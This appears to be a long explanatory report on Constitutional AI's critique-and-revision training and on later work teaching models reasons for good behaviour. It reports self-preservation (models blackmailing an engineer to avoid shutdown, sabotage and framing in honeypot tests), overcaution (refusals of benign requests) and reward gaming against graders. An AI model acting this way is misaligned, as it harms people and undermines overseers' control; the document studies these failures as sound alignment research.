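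The record for the wifi example starts with the user's question, "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" The answer begins "Hacking into your neighbor's wifi is an invasion of their privacy", then strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble. Someone reading this record could not tell that a model had first recommended an app for the hacking.

| Text | Who wrote it | Place in the training example |
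|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A crowdworker or a pretrained model | Input |
| Worked examples | The researchers | None |
| First draft | The helpful-only model | None |
| Critique request | The researchers | None |
| Critique | The helpful-only model | None |
| Revision request | The researchers | None |
| Revision | The helpful-only model | Answer to learn |

Each principle is a pair of requests, so removing the requests also removes the principle. SL-CAI is fine-tuned only on answers that another model wrote under the constitution's influence, not on the constitution itself. Changing a principle therefore doesn't affect the trained model until someone generates new revisions and fine-tunes again.

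Bai and colleagues describe their red-team prompts as partial conversations, taken from sessions in which crowdworkers tried to bait a model. A prompt can therefore include earlier replies in which an assistant went along with something harmful, and those replies stay in the training example as part of the input. In the worked example about arson, the assistant has already agreed to help by the time the user asks how to burn the house down. The revision opens by apologising for having agreed, which makes sense because the earlier reply is still in the prompt. A user would not understand an apology for the discarded first draft, so a usable revision has to make sense without that draft.

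### The size of the dataset

| | Red-team prompts | Helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 42,496 | 135,296 |
| Written by a model | 140,335 | 0 |
| Total prompts | 182,831 | 135,296 |
| Answers per prompt | 4 revisions | 2 ordinary answers |
| Training examples | 731,324 | 270,592 |

Together these make just over a million examples. The helpful-only model also wrote the ordinary answers, with no critique or revision. Bai and colleagues trained the model on each example once (one epoch), in batches of 1,024 sequences. If each example was one sequence, the whole stage needed only about 980 model updates.

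For each red-team prompt, the helpful-only model wrote nine pieces of text: a draft, four critiques and four revisions. That came to about 1.65 million pieces across the dataset, and the researchers discarded more than 900,000 of them.

Bai and colleagues are inconsistent about which revisions they kept. In the introduction, they write that they fine-tuned on the "final revised responses", but in the methods section they write that they used the revisions from all steps. The methods section is probably more accurate, because it fits a later passage about a series of models, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, each trained on revisions "up to and including" the one numbered in its name.

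Whether to keep all four revisions or only the last matters for reproducing the method, because the choice changes both the mix of training examples and what the model learns to write. Red-team prompts supply 73 percent of the examples with all four revisions but 40 percent with only the last, which makes ordinary helpful answers the majority. In the grocery example, keeping only the last revision would train the model on the one version that leaves out the law.

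### Which model learns from the records

In the body of the paper, Bai and colleagues specify that they fine-tuned a pretrained model. In the abstract they call it "the original model", which a reader could take to mean the helpful-only model. The helpful-only model generates the data but is not trained on it.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" does not discuss the choice to start the training from a pretrained model. One plausible advantage is that a pretrained model has no habit of complying with harmful requests, so the new training does not have to undo one.

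Scheurer and colleagues divided the work in a similar way, fine-tuning the plain version of GPT-3 on summaries that the instruction-tuned version had rewritten. *ITERALIGN* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the same model that wrote the revisions. GPT-4 reads the model's bad answers and proposes principles that would have prevented them. The model then revises its answers under each principle in turn and is fine-tuned on only the final versions.

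### What the training rewards

Call the prompt x and the revision r. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(r | x)

Here p_θ(r | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole revision after reading the prompt. A model predicts one token at a time, so the loss is a sum over the tokens r_1, r_2 and so on:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

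A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Bai and colleagues do not give a formula, but this is the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues give a token-by-token version for their own pipeline. The loss does not include the draft d or the critique c.

Developers differ on whether the prompt's tokens should count toward the loss. Scheurer and colleagues added a small weight on predicting the prompt. In *NaturalThoughts*, a study of training small models on a larger model's reasoning, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) left the question's tokens out of the loss. Bai and colleagues do not specify what they did. When the prompt is a partial conversation, leaving it out is safer, because counting it would also train the model to produce any harmful replies it contains.

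The draft and critique still affect the result, because they determine which revisions end up in the data. Let h stand for the helpful-only model and k for the principle drawn from the 16. The probability that one round of the loop produces a particular revision is

q(r | x) = (1/16) Σ_k Σ_d Σ_c h(d | x) · h(c | x, d, k) · h(r | x, d, c, k)

For every possible combination of draft, principle and critique, the formula multiplies the chance of that combination by the chance that it leads to r, then adds up the results. Scheurer and colleagues write the same kind of sum for their method, with a person's feedback in place of the model's critique.

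Nobody could calculate this sum, since the number of possible drafts is astronomical, but nobody has to. Running the loop once and keeping only the revision gives one random sample from q. Over many samples, the average loss for a prompt approaches

−Σ_r q(r | x) log p_θ(r | x)

which is lowest when p_θ(r | x) equals q(r | x). Training therefore pushes the new model to answer straight away with the same mix of answers that the helpful-only model reaches after drafting, criticising and rewriting. When the data includes all four rounds, the target is the average of the four rounds' distributions.

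Scheurer and colleagues started from an ideal distribution in which better answers are more likely, and used their version of q as a practical way to generate candidates. In principle, each candidate should then be weighted to correct for the difference between q and the ideal distribution, but they simplified the weights so that only the best-rated rewrite of each summary remained. Constitutional AI does not weight its revisions, so the model learns to imitate a revision that is still harmful as much as a good one.

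### The link to context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to answer without some text as it would answer with that text in its context. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes a general version in which the discarded text can include the model's own working. A teacher model gets a task with detailed instructions, works through it on a scratchpad and gives an answer. A function called the answer extractor removes the scratchpad. A student model, which starts as a copy of the teacher, then learns to give the answer from a much shorter prompt.

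Constitutional AI fits this description closely. The requests and worked examples correspond to the detailed instructions, the draft and critique to the scratchpad, and the step of keeping only the revision to the answer extractor.

Snell and colleagues tested the idea on adding numbers of up to eight digits. The teacher, a small model that used a scratchpad, got 93 percent of the hardest sums right. The student, which answered without a scratchpad, got none right before distillation and 95 percent afterwards, using an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. They also trained two comparison models to write both scratchpads and direct answers. When answering directly, the model that learned scratchpads first and then answers scored 72 percent, and the one that learned both together scored 61 percent. In this experiment, at least, training on answers alone produced better direct answers than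 training on scratchpads as well.

The method was much less successful with a larger model trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose from 1 percent to only 17 percent. That model was trained on 10,000 sums, mixed with more than 65,000 examples of other tasks so that it would not forget them, and it may have needed more training on addition. Its accuracy on simple word problems that involve adding two numbers rose from 17 to 30 percent. A model can evidently gain some of the benefit of working that is left out of its training data, but how much it gains varies a lot.

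In another of their experiments, which is closer to the case of critiques, the teacher's instructions for ten language tasks explained why certain example answers were right or wrong, and the student's instructions did not. The more the explanations had improved the teacher's answers on a task, the more the student gained from distillation (the correlation was 0.75). A critique should work the same way. The new model can learn from any improvement the critique makes to the revision, but a critique that doesn't change the revision adds nothing to the training data.

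The comparison has limits. A sum has one right answer, but there are many acceptable ways to decline to help a thief, so it is harder for a student to learn what the good answers have in common. Snell and colleagues also trained their student on an estimate of the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carries more information than the written text that Bai and colleagues used. Because Bai and colleagues' student was a pretrained model, it had to learn the helpful-only model's general manner as well as the effect of the critiques.

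Anthropic had already used a simpler form of context distillation, with one fixed prompt, to prepare the assistants in its April 2022 work. Bai and colleagues skipped that step when they trained the helpful-only model because reinforcement learning improved the models much more. The supervised stage of Constitutional AI does much the same thing as context distillation, although they do not describe it that way.

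### A hundred prompts, three ways of training

An invented example shows what different training targets would teach. Suppose that a developer runs one round on 100 red-team prompts, and 80 of the first drafts are harmful. The critique correctly identifies the problem in 48 of the 80 and gets it wrong in the other 32. After a correct critique, 5 percent of revisions are still harmful, and after a wrong one, 25 percent are. Suppose also that the 20 harmless drafts get sound critiques and stay harmless. The expected number of harmful revisions is

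48 × 0.05 + 32 × 0.25 = 2.4 + 8 = 10.4

The developer could train the model on the prompt and revision, as Anthropic did, or on the whole transcript, so that it learns to write the draft, the critique and the revision. The developer could also give the model the whole transcript but compute the loss only on the revision.

| What the loss covers | Harmful drafts to imitate | Wrong critiques to imitate | Harmful revisions to imitate | What the model practises |
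|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, given the prompt | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | Answering |
| Whole transcript, given the prompt | 80 | 32 | 10.4 | Drafting, criticising and rewriting |
| Revision, given prompt, draft and critique | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | Rewriting |

The loss for the whole transcript splits into three parts:

−log p_θ(d, c, r | x) = −log p_θ(d | x) − log p_θ(c | x, d) − log p_θ(r | x, d, c)

The first part trains the model to write the harmful draft immediately after the prompt. A model that learned the pattern perfectly would end with a harmful revision only 10.4 percent of the time, but it would first write a harmful draft for 80 percent of these prompts. Users would see those drafts unless the developer hid everything before the revision.

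The draft can also make up a large part of the training signal, because every token counts equally. In the first round of the grocery example, the draft is 94 words, the critique 67 and the revision 37. If the model were trained on all three, nearly half of the words it learned to write would be advice on shoplifting, and less than a fifth would be the answer the developer wanted.

Computing the loss only on the revision avoids this, but the model then practises with a draft and a critique in its context, and a user supplies neither. This training doesn't directly change what the model writes when given only a prompt. Some of the skill may still carry over, as it did for the mathematics model that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained with critiques and tested without them. But for an assistant that has to avoid harm on its first attempt, training it to respond well to the prompt alone is more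 direct.

In the invented example, wrong critiques lead to eight of the 10.4 harmful revisions, and those revisions stay in the dataset after the critiques are dropped, with no record of what caused them. The critiques can still be useful if the developer saves them in a separate file. If the developer could identify the 32 wrong ones, removing those examples would leave 68, with 2.4 harmful revisions among them, or 3.5 percent.

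### Why leave the critiques out?

Bai and colleagues never explain in the main text or the appendices why they left the critiques out. The following reasons are inferences from how the method works.

The most basic reason for leaving out the drafts and critiques is that an assistant's training data should look like conversations with an assistant. A prompt and a revision have the same format as the ordinary helpful answers, so both can go into one dataset. The format also suits the next stage, in which the feedback model compares two finished answers to the same prompt. If SL-CAI had written a draft and a critique before each answer, the researchers would have had to remove them or let the feedback model judge them too.

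The strongest reason to drop the drafts and critiques is probably that the drafts are harmful. The loop needs drafts with plenty of harm to correct, and these are about the worst text a new assistant could imitate. Without the draft, the critique no longer makes sense as written, because it refers to "the assistant's last response". A developer who wanted to keep the reasoning but not the draft would have to rewrite the critique as thoughts about the user's request.

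In the first phase of *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues compute the loss on the whole transcript, including the draft, the decision to keep or revise it, and any critique and revision. Their drafts are safer to imitate than Anthropic's because the model is given a set of principles before it writes them. The second phase rewards the model for revisions that improve on its drafts, so the model could earn the reward by writing worse drafts. To discourage this, Bell and colleagues have a judge model compare each new draft with one from the untrained model, and they penalise the new draft if it is judged worse.

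Leaving out the critiques also keeps the model from learning to write inaccurate ones. The alternative is to keep the critiques and try to filter out the inaccurate ones. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to alternate between steps of reasoning and critiques of those steps. A stronger model writes the critiques for the training data, and a program checks the final answer to each problem. If the stronger model's verdict on that answer disagrees with the program's check, the whole example is discarded. This filter tests only the last verdict, so mistaken critiques of earlier steps can get through. It would not work for critiques about harm, because no program can determine whether an answer about theft or consent is acceptable.

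The last reason is to save computation. SL-CAI writes only one answer, so drafting and criticising use computation when the developer builds the dataset, not every time someone asks a question. Snell and colleagues had the same aim in removing scratchpads. The models that Bell and colleagues trained to write everything out produced an average of 1,424 tokens per prompt, compared with 238 before training. Their final answers averaged 568 tokens, so longer answers account for some of the increase, but about 60 percent of their output came before the final answer.

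In 2022, all four reasons favored leaving the critiques out of the training data. Only two of them, the harmful drafts and the mismatch in format, follow directly from the design of the critique and revision loop. More accurate critiques and cheaper computation would weaken the other two.

### What the shorter record costs

A prompt paired with its revision shows the new model what to write but not what was wrong with the original response. The model has to learn the rule from many examples. Sometimes the revision contains the reason, as in the wifi example. When it doesn't, two very different critiques can lead to the same polite refusal, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases.

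Evidence from a related problem suggests that this loss can be serious. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to grade short stories as a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, did. The stronger model wrote a detailed assessment of each story before scoring it. Some graders learned to reproduce the whole assessment and others only the score. Ye and Benton then used the graders as the reward for a model learning to write stories. The score-only graders were much less robust. The story-writing model soon found ways to raise its score that the stronger model did not consider improvements, and the graders' judgements quickly diverged from the stronger model's.

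The result does not transfer directly. A grader has to apply its standards to stories unlike any it has seen, including ones that exploit its weaknesses, and it can learn very little about those standards from a score alone. A revision is a full answer, so it contains far more information than a score. But an assistant also receives requests that its training did not cover, and a model that has seen only finished answers may have learned their wording better than the reasons behind them.

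SL-CAI also cannot adapt to new principles through critique and revision, the method that produced its training data, because it never practised applying a principle. Bell and colleagues compared a version of Constitutional AI with their own method by training the same seven-billion-parameter model both ways and giving both results principles that neither had seen. A judge model preferred the answers from their method 77 percent of the time, with 72 percent on medical questions and 59 percent on financial ones. The critiques are not the only possible cause of the difference, because their model also learned from text written by GPT-4.1 and practised on varied sets of principles, whereas Constitutional AI trains for one fixed list.

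Another drawback is that SL-CAI leaves no visible record of how it reached an answer. If it refuses a reasonable request, a developer can't check a draft and critique to see which principle caused the refusal, because the model wrote neither. The critiques from the original loop are of limited use because they describe how a different model revised different answers. At most, they can show what kind of objection was common in the data. Bell and colleagues consider the written trace a main benefit of their approach, although they warn that it may not reflect the reasoning behind the final answer.

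A developer can keep the reasoning in some examples and drop it from others. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li and colleagues trained a model on the full reasoning for hard questions and on the final answer alone for the rest. They counted a question as hard if two large models, one that reasons at length and one that does not, gave different answers. The resulting model could adjust how much it wrote to the difficulty of the question, and achieved a better balance of accuracy and length. A similar approach might work for harmlessness training. Most red-team prompts ask for something so plainly wrong that a refusal needs no analysis, so a developer could keep written reasoning only for borderline requests. This is only a suggestion, because the questions in the study came from science and other academic subjects.

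### The same format in 2026

Developers who follow the original method still train on the pair alone. *Beyond Preferences* examines whether principles drawn from people's own reasons and values are better, using a method called Grounded Constitutional AI. To compare two constitutions, the researchers trained a model on each, using 2,000 prompts from a public red-teaming collection.

The critique matters more in *Beyond Preferences* than in Anthropic's method. Anthropic's revision requests repeat much of the principle, but *Beyond Preferences* includes it only in the critique template. The revision template contains the user's request, the original answer and the critique, along with an instruction to use only that critique. Apart from a general instruction to refuse unsafe requests, the principle can affect the revision only through the critique, which the researchers then leave out of the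 training data.

The revision template also includes an instruction not to refer directly to the initial answer, which is sensible because the new model will never receive that answer. It also calls for a short, clear revision, which leaves less room for the reasons in the critique.

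## Keeping reasons inside the answer

A revision can repeat the critique's reasons, as in the wifi example, so the new model can learn to explain its refusals without training on the critiques themselves. How many of the reasons the training data includes depends on what the helpful-only model writes in its revisions.

### Refusals that explain themselves

Bai and colleagues listed three ways to make an assistant's training more transparent: writing the training goals as a short list of principles, having models reason step by step when they judge answers, and having the assistant explain its refusals. They also wanted the assistant to explain refusals because they hoped to automate red-teaming on a much larger scale, and expected that such intensive training for harmlessness would otherwise produce a model that simply refuses to help.

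The sample answers in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" show what the researchers wanted to change. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the assistant trained on human feedback replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". RL-CAI, the assistant trained with Constitutional AI, explained that racial bias in the criminal justice system leads to more arrests, more serious charges and longer sentences. The assistant trained on human feedback even declined to suggest a career path for a woman. RL-CAI had also been through reinforcement learning, so its better answers can't be attributed to the revisions alone.

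None of the 16 revision requests asks the model to give reasons for a refusal. Most ask it to remove harmful content, and two add that it should politely address the user's harmful assumptions. A model could satisfy most of them with "I can't help with that". The reasons in the revisions must come from elsewhere in the context, such as the critique or the worked examples, or from the helpful-only model's tendency to explain its answers.

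In the grocery example, some of the reasons in the revised answers probably came from the critiques. The third critique mentions theft's harmful effects on society, and the revision that follows is the first to warn that theft harms other people. But the first critique's claim about lower-income communities never appears in a revision, so revision can also filter out a weak reason.

An answer can also give reasons and still be a poor training example. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", RL-CAI objected to the stereotype, then urged the user, who had not mentioned employing anyone, to become an "equal opportunity employer" and suggested therapy in case they struggled with these issues. A model fine-tuned on answers like this would learn to give unneeded advice along with the explanation. A developer who wants useful explanations should probably ask for them in the revision request and specify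 that they address the user's question.

### Good behaviour with and without good reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* provides the most direct evidence on what reasons add to training. In it, Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix a failure in Anthropic's own models. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could use tools to act on their own. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials.

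A test like this is called a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave. The researchers used three, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They averaged the results into a misalignment rate, the share of trials in which the model took the harmful option. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of these experiments, started at 22 percent.

The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers sampled responses, used a model to filter out those in which the assistant misbehaved, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts. The misalignment rate fell only to 15 percent. Filtering by preference-model score worked even less well. The researchers believe the preference model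 itself was poor at judging how an assistant should behave in these situations.

They then changed how the model wrote the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message. They removed those instructions before training, as in context distillation. In some versions, they asked the model only to be honest, or only to defer to human decisions. In the best version, they asked it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and oppose deception. If a rule seemed unjust, it should argue for changing the rule but leave the final decision to humans.

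The researchers again removed any transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the rest reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

The assistants in two of the transcripts both behave well, but the one written under the best system prompt devotes more of its response to its ethical obligations. In the transcript written without extra instructions, an assistant that inspects boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It weighs the safety of the vessels against the pressure to work quickly, then refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. In the transcript written under the best system prompt, an assistant has a chance to tamper with performance data. It reasons that this would falsify records, agrees that the performance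 measure is unfair, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test can produce a good score without much improvement elsewhere. Anthropic used such data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

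Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset called "difficult advice" that looked quite different from the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks Claude when defensive measures should require human approval. Staff must currently approve any measure that might affect more than 10 percent of network capacity. The company introduced this rule after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay. Claude declines to choose a threshold because it doesn't know the grid well enough, and because operations teams, executives and possibly regulators should make a decision this serious. It suggests investigating what caused the earlier failure,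 automating only low-impact measures that are easy to reverse, and speeding up approval. Little of this answer would remain without the reasons.

The researchers produced the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
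4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for instance by removing details that a real user would be unlikely to include.
5. Generate a response under an added system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in its context, then rewrite the response to follow that section as closely as possible.

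They also trained models on versions of the dataset made without step 4 or step 6. The table compares these with the earlier results.

| Training data | Approximate tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Well-behaved transcripts from scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, best added system prompt | 29 million | About 3% |
| Larger version of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
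| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without rewriting the prompts (step 4) | Not reported | 2% |
| Difficult advice without rewriting the responses (step 6) | Not reported | 19% |

The full advice dataset worked as well as the largest set of test-like transcripts while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. Skipping the prompt rewrite changed the result by less than the margin of error. Skipping the response rewrite removed nearly all the benefit.

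That last step closely resembles critique and revision. A model receives an existing answer and part of a constitution and rewrites the answer, and only the new version goes into training. But the model rewrites the answer once, using a section chosen to fit the scenario, whereas the 2022 loop runs four rounds with randomly drawn principles. The first draft is also likely to be much better, because the model is told to follow the constitution when writing it. The description includes a review but no separate written critique.

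Kutasov and colleagues used written critiques when they generated documents about the constitution for another experiment. They told Claude to list a document's problems, then write an improved version between two tags. The tagged text had to be the document itself, not the review, and Claude could copy a good document unchanged. The critique could guide the rewrite, but the training data came from the improved documents, much as in the 2022 method.

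### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues credit the lower misalignment rates mainly to the reasons in the answers. Their results clearly show that some well-behaved answers make much better training data than others, but show less clearly how much of the difference comes from the reasons.

One problem is that the weaker dataset also contained reasons. The boat-inspection assistant refused sabotage and briefly explained why. The experiment therefore compared answers that contained more ethical reasoning with answers that contained less, and had no condition in which the assistant behaved well without explanation.

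The added system prompts could also have changed what the assistant did. The filter removed transcripts in which it misbehaved, but kept those in which it ignored the temptation and those in which it reported the problem. The best prompt asked the assistant to be open and to leave the final decision to humans. A model that learned those habits would be less likely to blackmail anyone, even if it learned nothing from the explanations. Differences in dataset size are a less likely cause, because the researchers repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results.

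The result for step 6 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Claude was asked to make the response fit the constitution better, which could mean correcting bad advice or changing the tone as well as explaining more. The unrevised responses already came from a model with an added system prompt, but training on them reduced misalignment only from 22 to 19 percent. In the test-like scenarios, an added system prompt had been enough to reach 3 percent. Perhaps advice has to be especially good before it affects how a model acts in a very different situation, but the system prompts also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison.

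A cleaner experiment would start with one set of good answers and remove the explanations while keeping every decision and recommendation the same. Researchers could train one model on the original answers, a second on the answers without explanations, and a third on the answers with explanations taken from other examples. If the reasons matter, the first model should do best. Kutasov and colleagues did not report a comparison like this. A developer using Constitutional AI could run one on a sample of revisions, though removing the explanations would also leave less text to train on.

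The three honeypot tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and the differences between rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent are too small to rank the best datasets with confidence. The model trained on difficult advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures, so the gain is less likely to be specific to the honeypots. But most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the researchers caution that other companies might get different results.

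The honeypots test whether a model will pursue its own goal by harmful means, such as blackmailing an engineer, while the 2022 red-team prompts test whether SL-CAI responds well when a user asks for something harmful. Reasons may help less with a question about shoplifting, where the right response is usually obvious, than in an unfamiliar situation where a model has to work out what is wrong.

### Explanations that come before a decision

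The reasons in all these datasets are explanations written for the user, because Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, which lets Claude write a reasoning trace before it answers. Their results therefore can't show whether training on hidden traces, or on separate critiques, would have the same effect.

However, an explanation inside an answer can partly serve the purpose of a trace if it comes before the decision, just as a critique can affect a revision only if it comes before the revision. In the transcript about performance data, the assistant considers its obligations before it decides what to do.

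A sample from the blackmail test suggests that models learn to deliberate in this way. After training on difficult advice, a model that was about to be shut down listed five options, including blackmail. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and decided to comply because the company had followed a legitimate process. The advice data never put an assistant in that position. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the change, but the training may have improved the reasoning that models write before they act as well as their immediate responses.

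This matters for Constitutional AI because a revision can put its reasons before or after the refusal. In the wifi example, the invasion of privacy comes before the advice against hacking. If the revision had opened with a flat refusal, SL-CAI would have learned to decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order affects a model trained on revisions. A developer could test this by training one model on revisions that put the reasons first and another on the same revisions with the refusal first.

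### Reasons in the constitution and in stories

Anthropic's current constitution, unlike the 2022 principles, gives reasons for most of its guidance. Askell and Carlsmith argue in *Claude's Constitution* that good judgement and a few well-understood rules tend to generalise better than unexplained constraints. They give the example of teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If Claude followed the rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

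The same could happen with revisions. A model trained on thousands of refusals with no stated reasons might learn that avoiding trouble is what matters, even if every critique that led to those refusals was about preventing harm to others.

Anthropic says Claude uses the current constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including responses, rankings, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and material that helps Claude learn and understand it. Anthropic doesn't mention critiques, but its list isn't meant to be complete. In an earlier post about Claude's constitution, Anthropic wrote that in the first phase the model "is trained to critique and revise its own responses". Taken literally, this implies that the model learns to write critiques, which SL-CAI did not.

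Kutasov and colleagues also tested teaching the reasons outside conversations, by training models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. A story can include a character's reasons for a decision and feelings about it, which would be awkward in most replies to a user. In one experiment, training on a large collection of documents with an emphasis on such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They think portraying good psychological health helps, but any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might be enough.

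When the researchers converted the documents into questions and answers about the assistant's values, models trained on them recalled the constitution less accurately. The researchers suspect models mostly acquire knowledge from documents during pretraining and learn from chats how to use it. If so, revisions may be a good way to teach a model how to respond but a poor way to teach it the principles behind the responses.

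Explaining a principle to a model also differs from requiring the model to explain every refusal to users, which Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may keep its reasons to itself when it thinks this is prudent, as long as it makes clear that it isn't helping. They also warn against unnecessary caveats and lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. Revisions written to this standard would sometimes be short refusals with no explanation. A developer who trained on them would have to teach the missing reasons through other data, such as documents or advice.

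## How the revised data goes wrong and how to check it

A model fine-tuned on revisions learns whatever they have in common, including patterns the revision process introduced by accident. If thousands of revisions end with the same cheerful farewell, the model learns the farewell along with the refusals. A replication of Constitutional AI with a small model seems to have had this problem.

### Repeated farewells in Llama 3-8B

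Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reproduced both stages of the method with Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Zhang first fine-tuned it on Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions and answers. The model then critiqued and revised its own answers to red-team questions from Anthropic's public collection, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 questions paired with the revised answers.

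In the second stage, GPT-4o served as the feedback model. Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate preference model.

The table compares the final model with the version trained only on Alpaca-GPT4. HeX-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

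| Measure | Alpaca-GPT4 only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HeX-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became much safer, though two-fifths of the attacks still succeeded. More than four-fifths of the lost helpfulness came in the second turn. Zhang suggests that the model may decline some toxic questions, but that would not obviously affect follow-up questions more than opening ones. Perhaps the model needed more training on multi-turn conversations. Anthropic mixed ordinary helpful answers into the revisions, but Zhang does not mention doing so. The second stage may also have reduced helpfulness. In Zhang's example comparison, GPT-4o preferred an answer that declined to name famous bank robbers on the grounds that it would take too much research.

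The final model also got stuck repeating itself at the end of some answers. In one sample, it kept inviting further questions and wishing the user a great day, with a smiley each time. Zhang found that many revisions in the training data contained repeated emojis and concluded that the model had overfitted to them.

### Whether the emojis were to blame

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) supports the general idea. The researchers sorted training text into six parts by how often it repeated pairs of words, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 on two datasets. When 5.5 percent of the word pairs in the training data were repeats, 15.1 percent of the word pairs in the model's output were repeats. When the training data had 10.3 percent, the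 output had 54.1 percent. The datasets also differed in other ways, since one contained instructions and answers and the other came from Wikipedia.

Zhang's specific explanation is less certain, because the revisions repeated emojis while the model repeated whole sentences. Zhang also did not report how many revisions had the problem, or train a comparison model on data without the emojis.

A narrow dataset might be enough to cause loops. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a model that repeated one sentence pattern up to the length limit on all 27 synthetic test inputs, which closely resembled its training data. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the output format. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled whether loops come from the training text or from properties of the trained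 network.

A software error can also produce endless farewells. Training examples finish with a special token that marks the end of the answer. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning tool, this token must match the conversation format or answers will not end correctly. If the training code leaves the token out of the loss, the model doesn't learn to stop, and it may follow one goodbye with another because that is the most likely continuation. A developer should rule this out first, because checking a few processed examples takes minutes.

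Zhang calls the failure "model collapse", but that term usually means that a model gets worse over repeated rounds of training on its own output. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that at least eight definitions are in use. Zhang also suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. Zhang tested only one model size, which cannot establish that, and Hugging Face did not report any loops in its replication with a seven-billion-parameter model.

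### A student project that cleaned the data

Zhang had proposed cleaning the revisions with a stronger model, and tried it in 2026 in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a solo student project for a Stanford course. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, redundant sign-offs, emojis, stray non-English characters and unfinished final fragments. Zhang told it to preserve the meaning, add nothing, and never turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

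Zhang cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning, and the pairs of answers before GPT-4o compared them. The second cleaning was meant to remove any repetition the model still produced after training on clean revisions, since the preference stage might reinforce it.

Training went smoothly. The fine-tuning loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73, and during DPO the share of pairs in which the model favoured the answer GPT-4o had chosen rose from 32 to 68 percent. The project presents these curves as evidence that cleaning prevented the collapse, but they don't show how the finished model behaves, because the loss can fall smoothly while the model picks up a bad habit.

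Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition but reported no results from them. Zhang also did not train a new model on uncleaned data for comparison, and the cleaned preference set was about twice as large as the original. So the project shows that the cleaned data can be used for training, but not that cleaning stops the loops or restores the lost helpfulness.

### How many revisions to read

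Automatic counts can cover a whole dataset, but someone also has to read a sample. *ActReview* (2026), which rewrote peer reviews as training data, gives a useful example. The researchers drew 500 rewritten examples spread across venues, years and types of weakness, graded each on several criteria, and measured how often the graders agreed. They judged 84.8 percent acceptable overall, and separate pass rates for each criterion showed where the rewriting was weakest.

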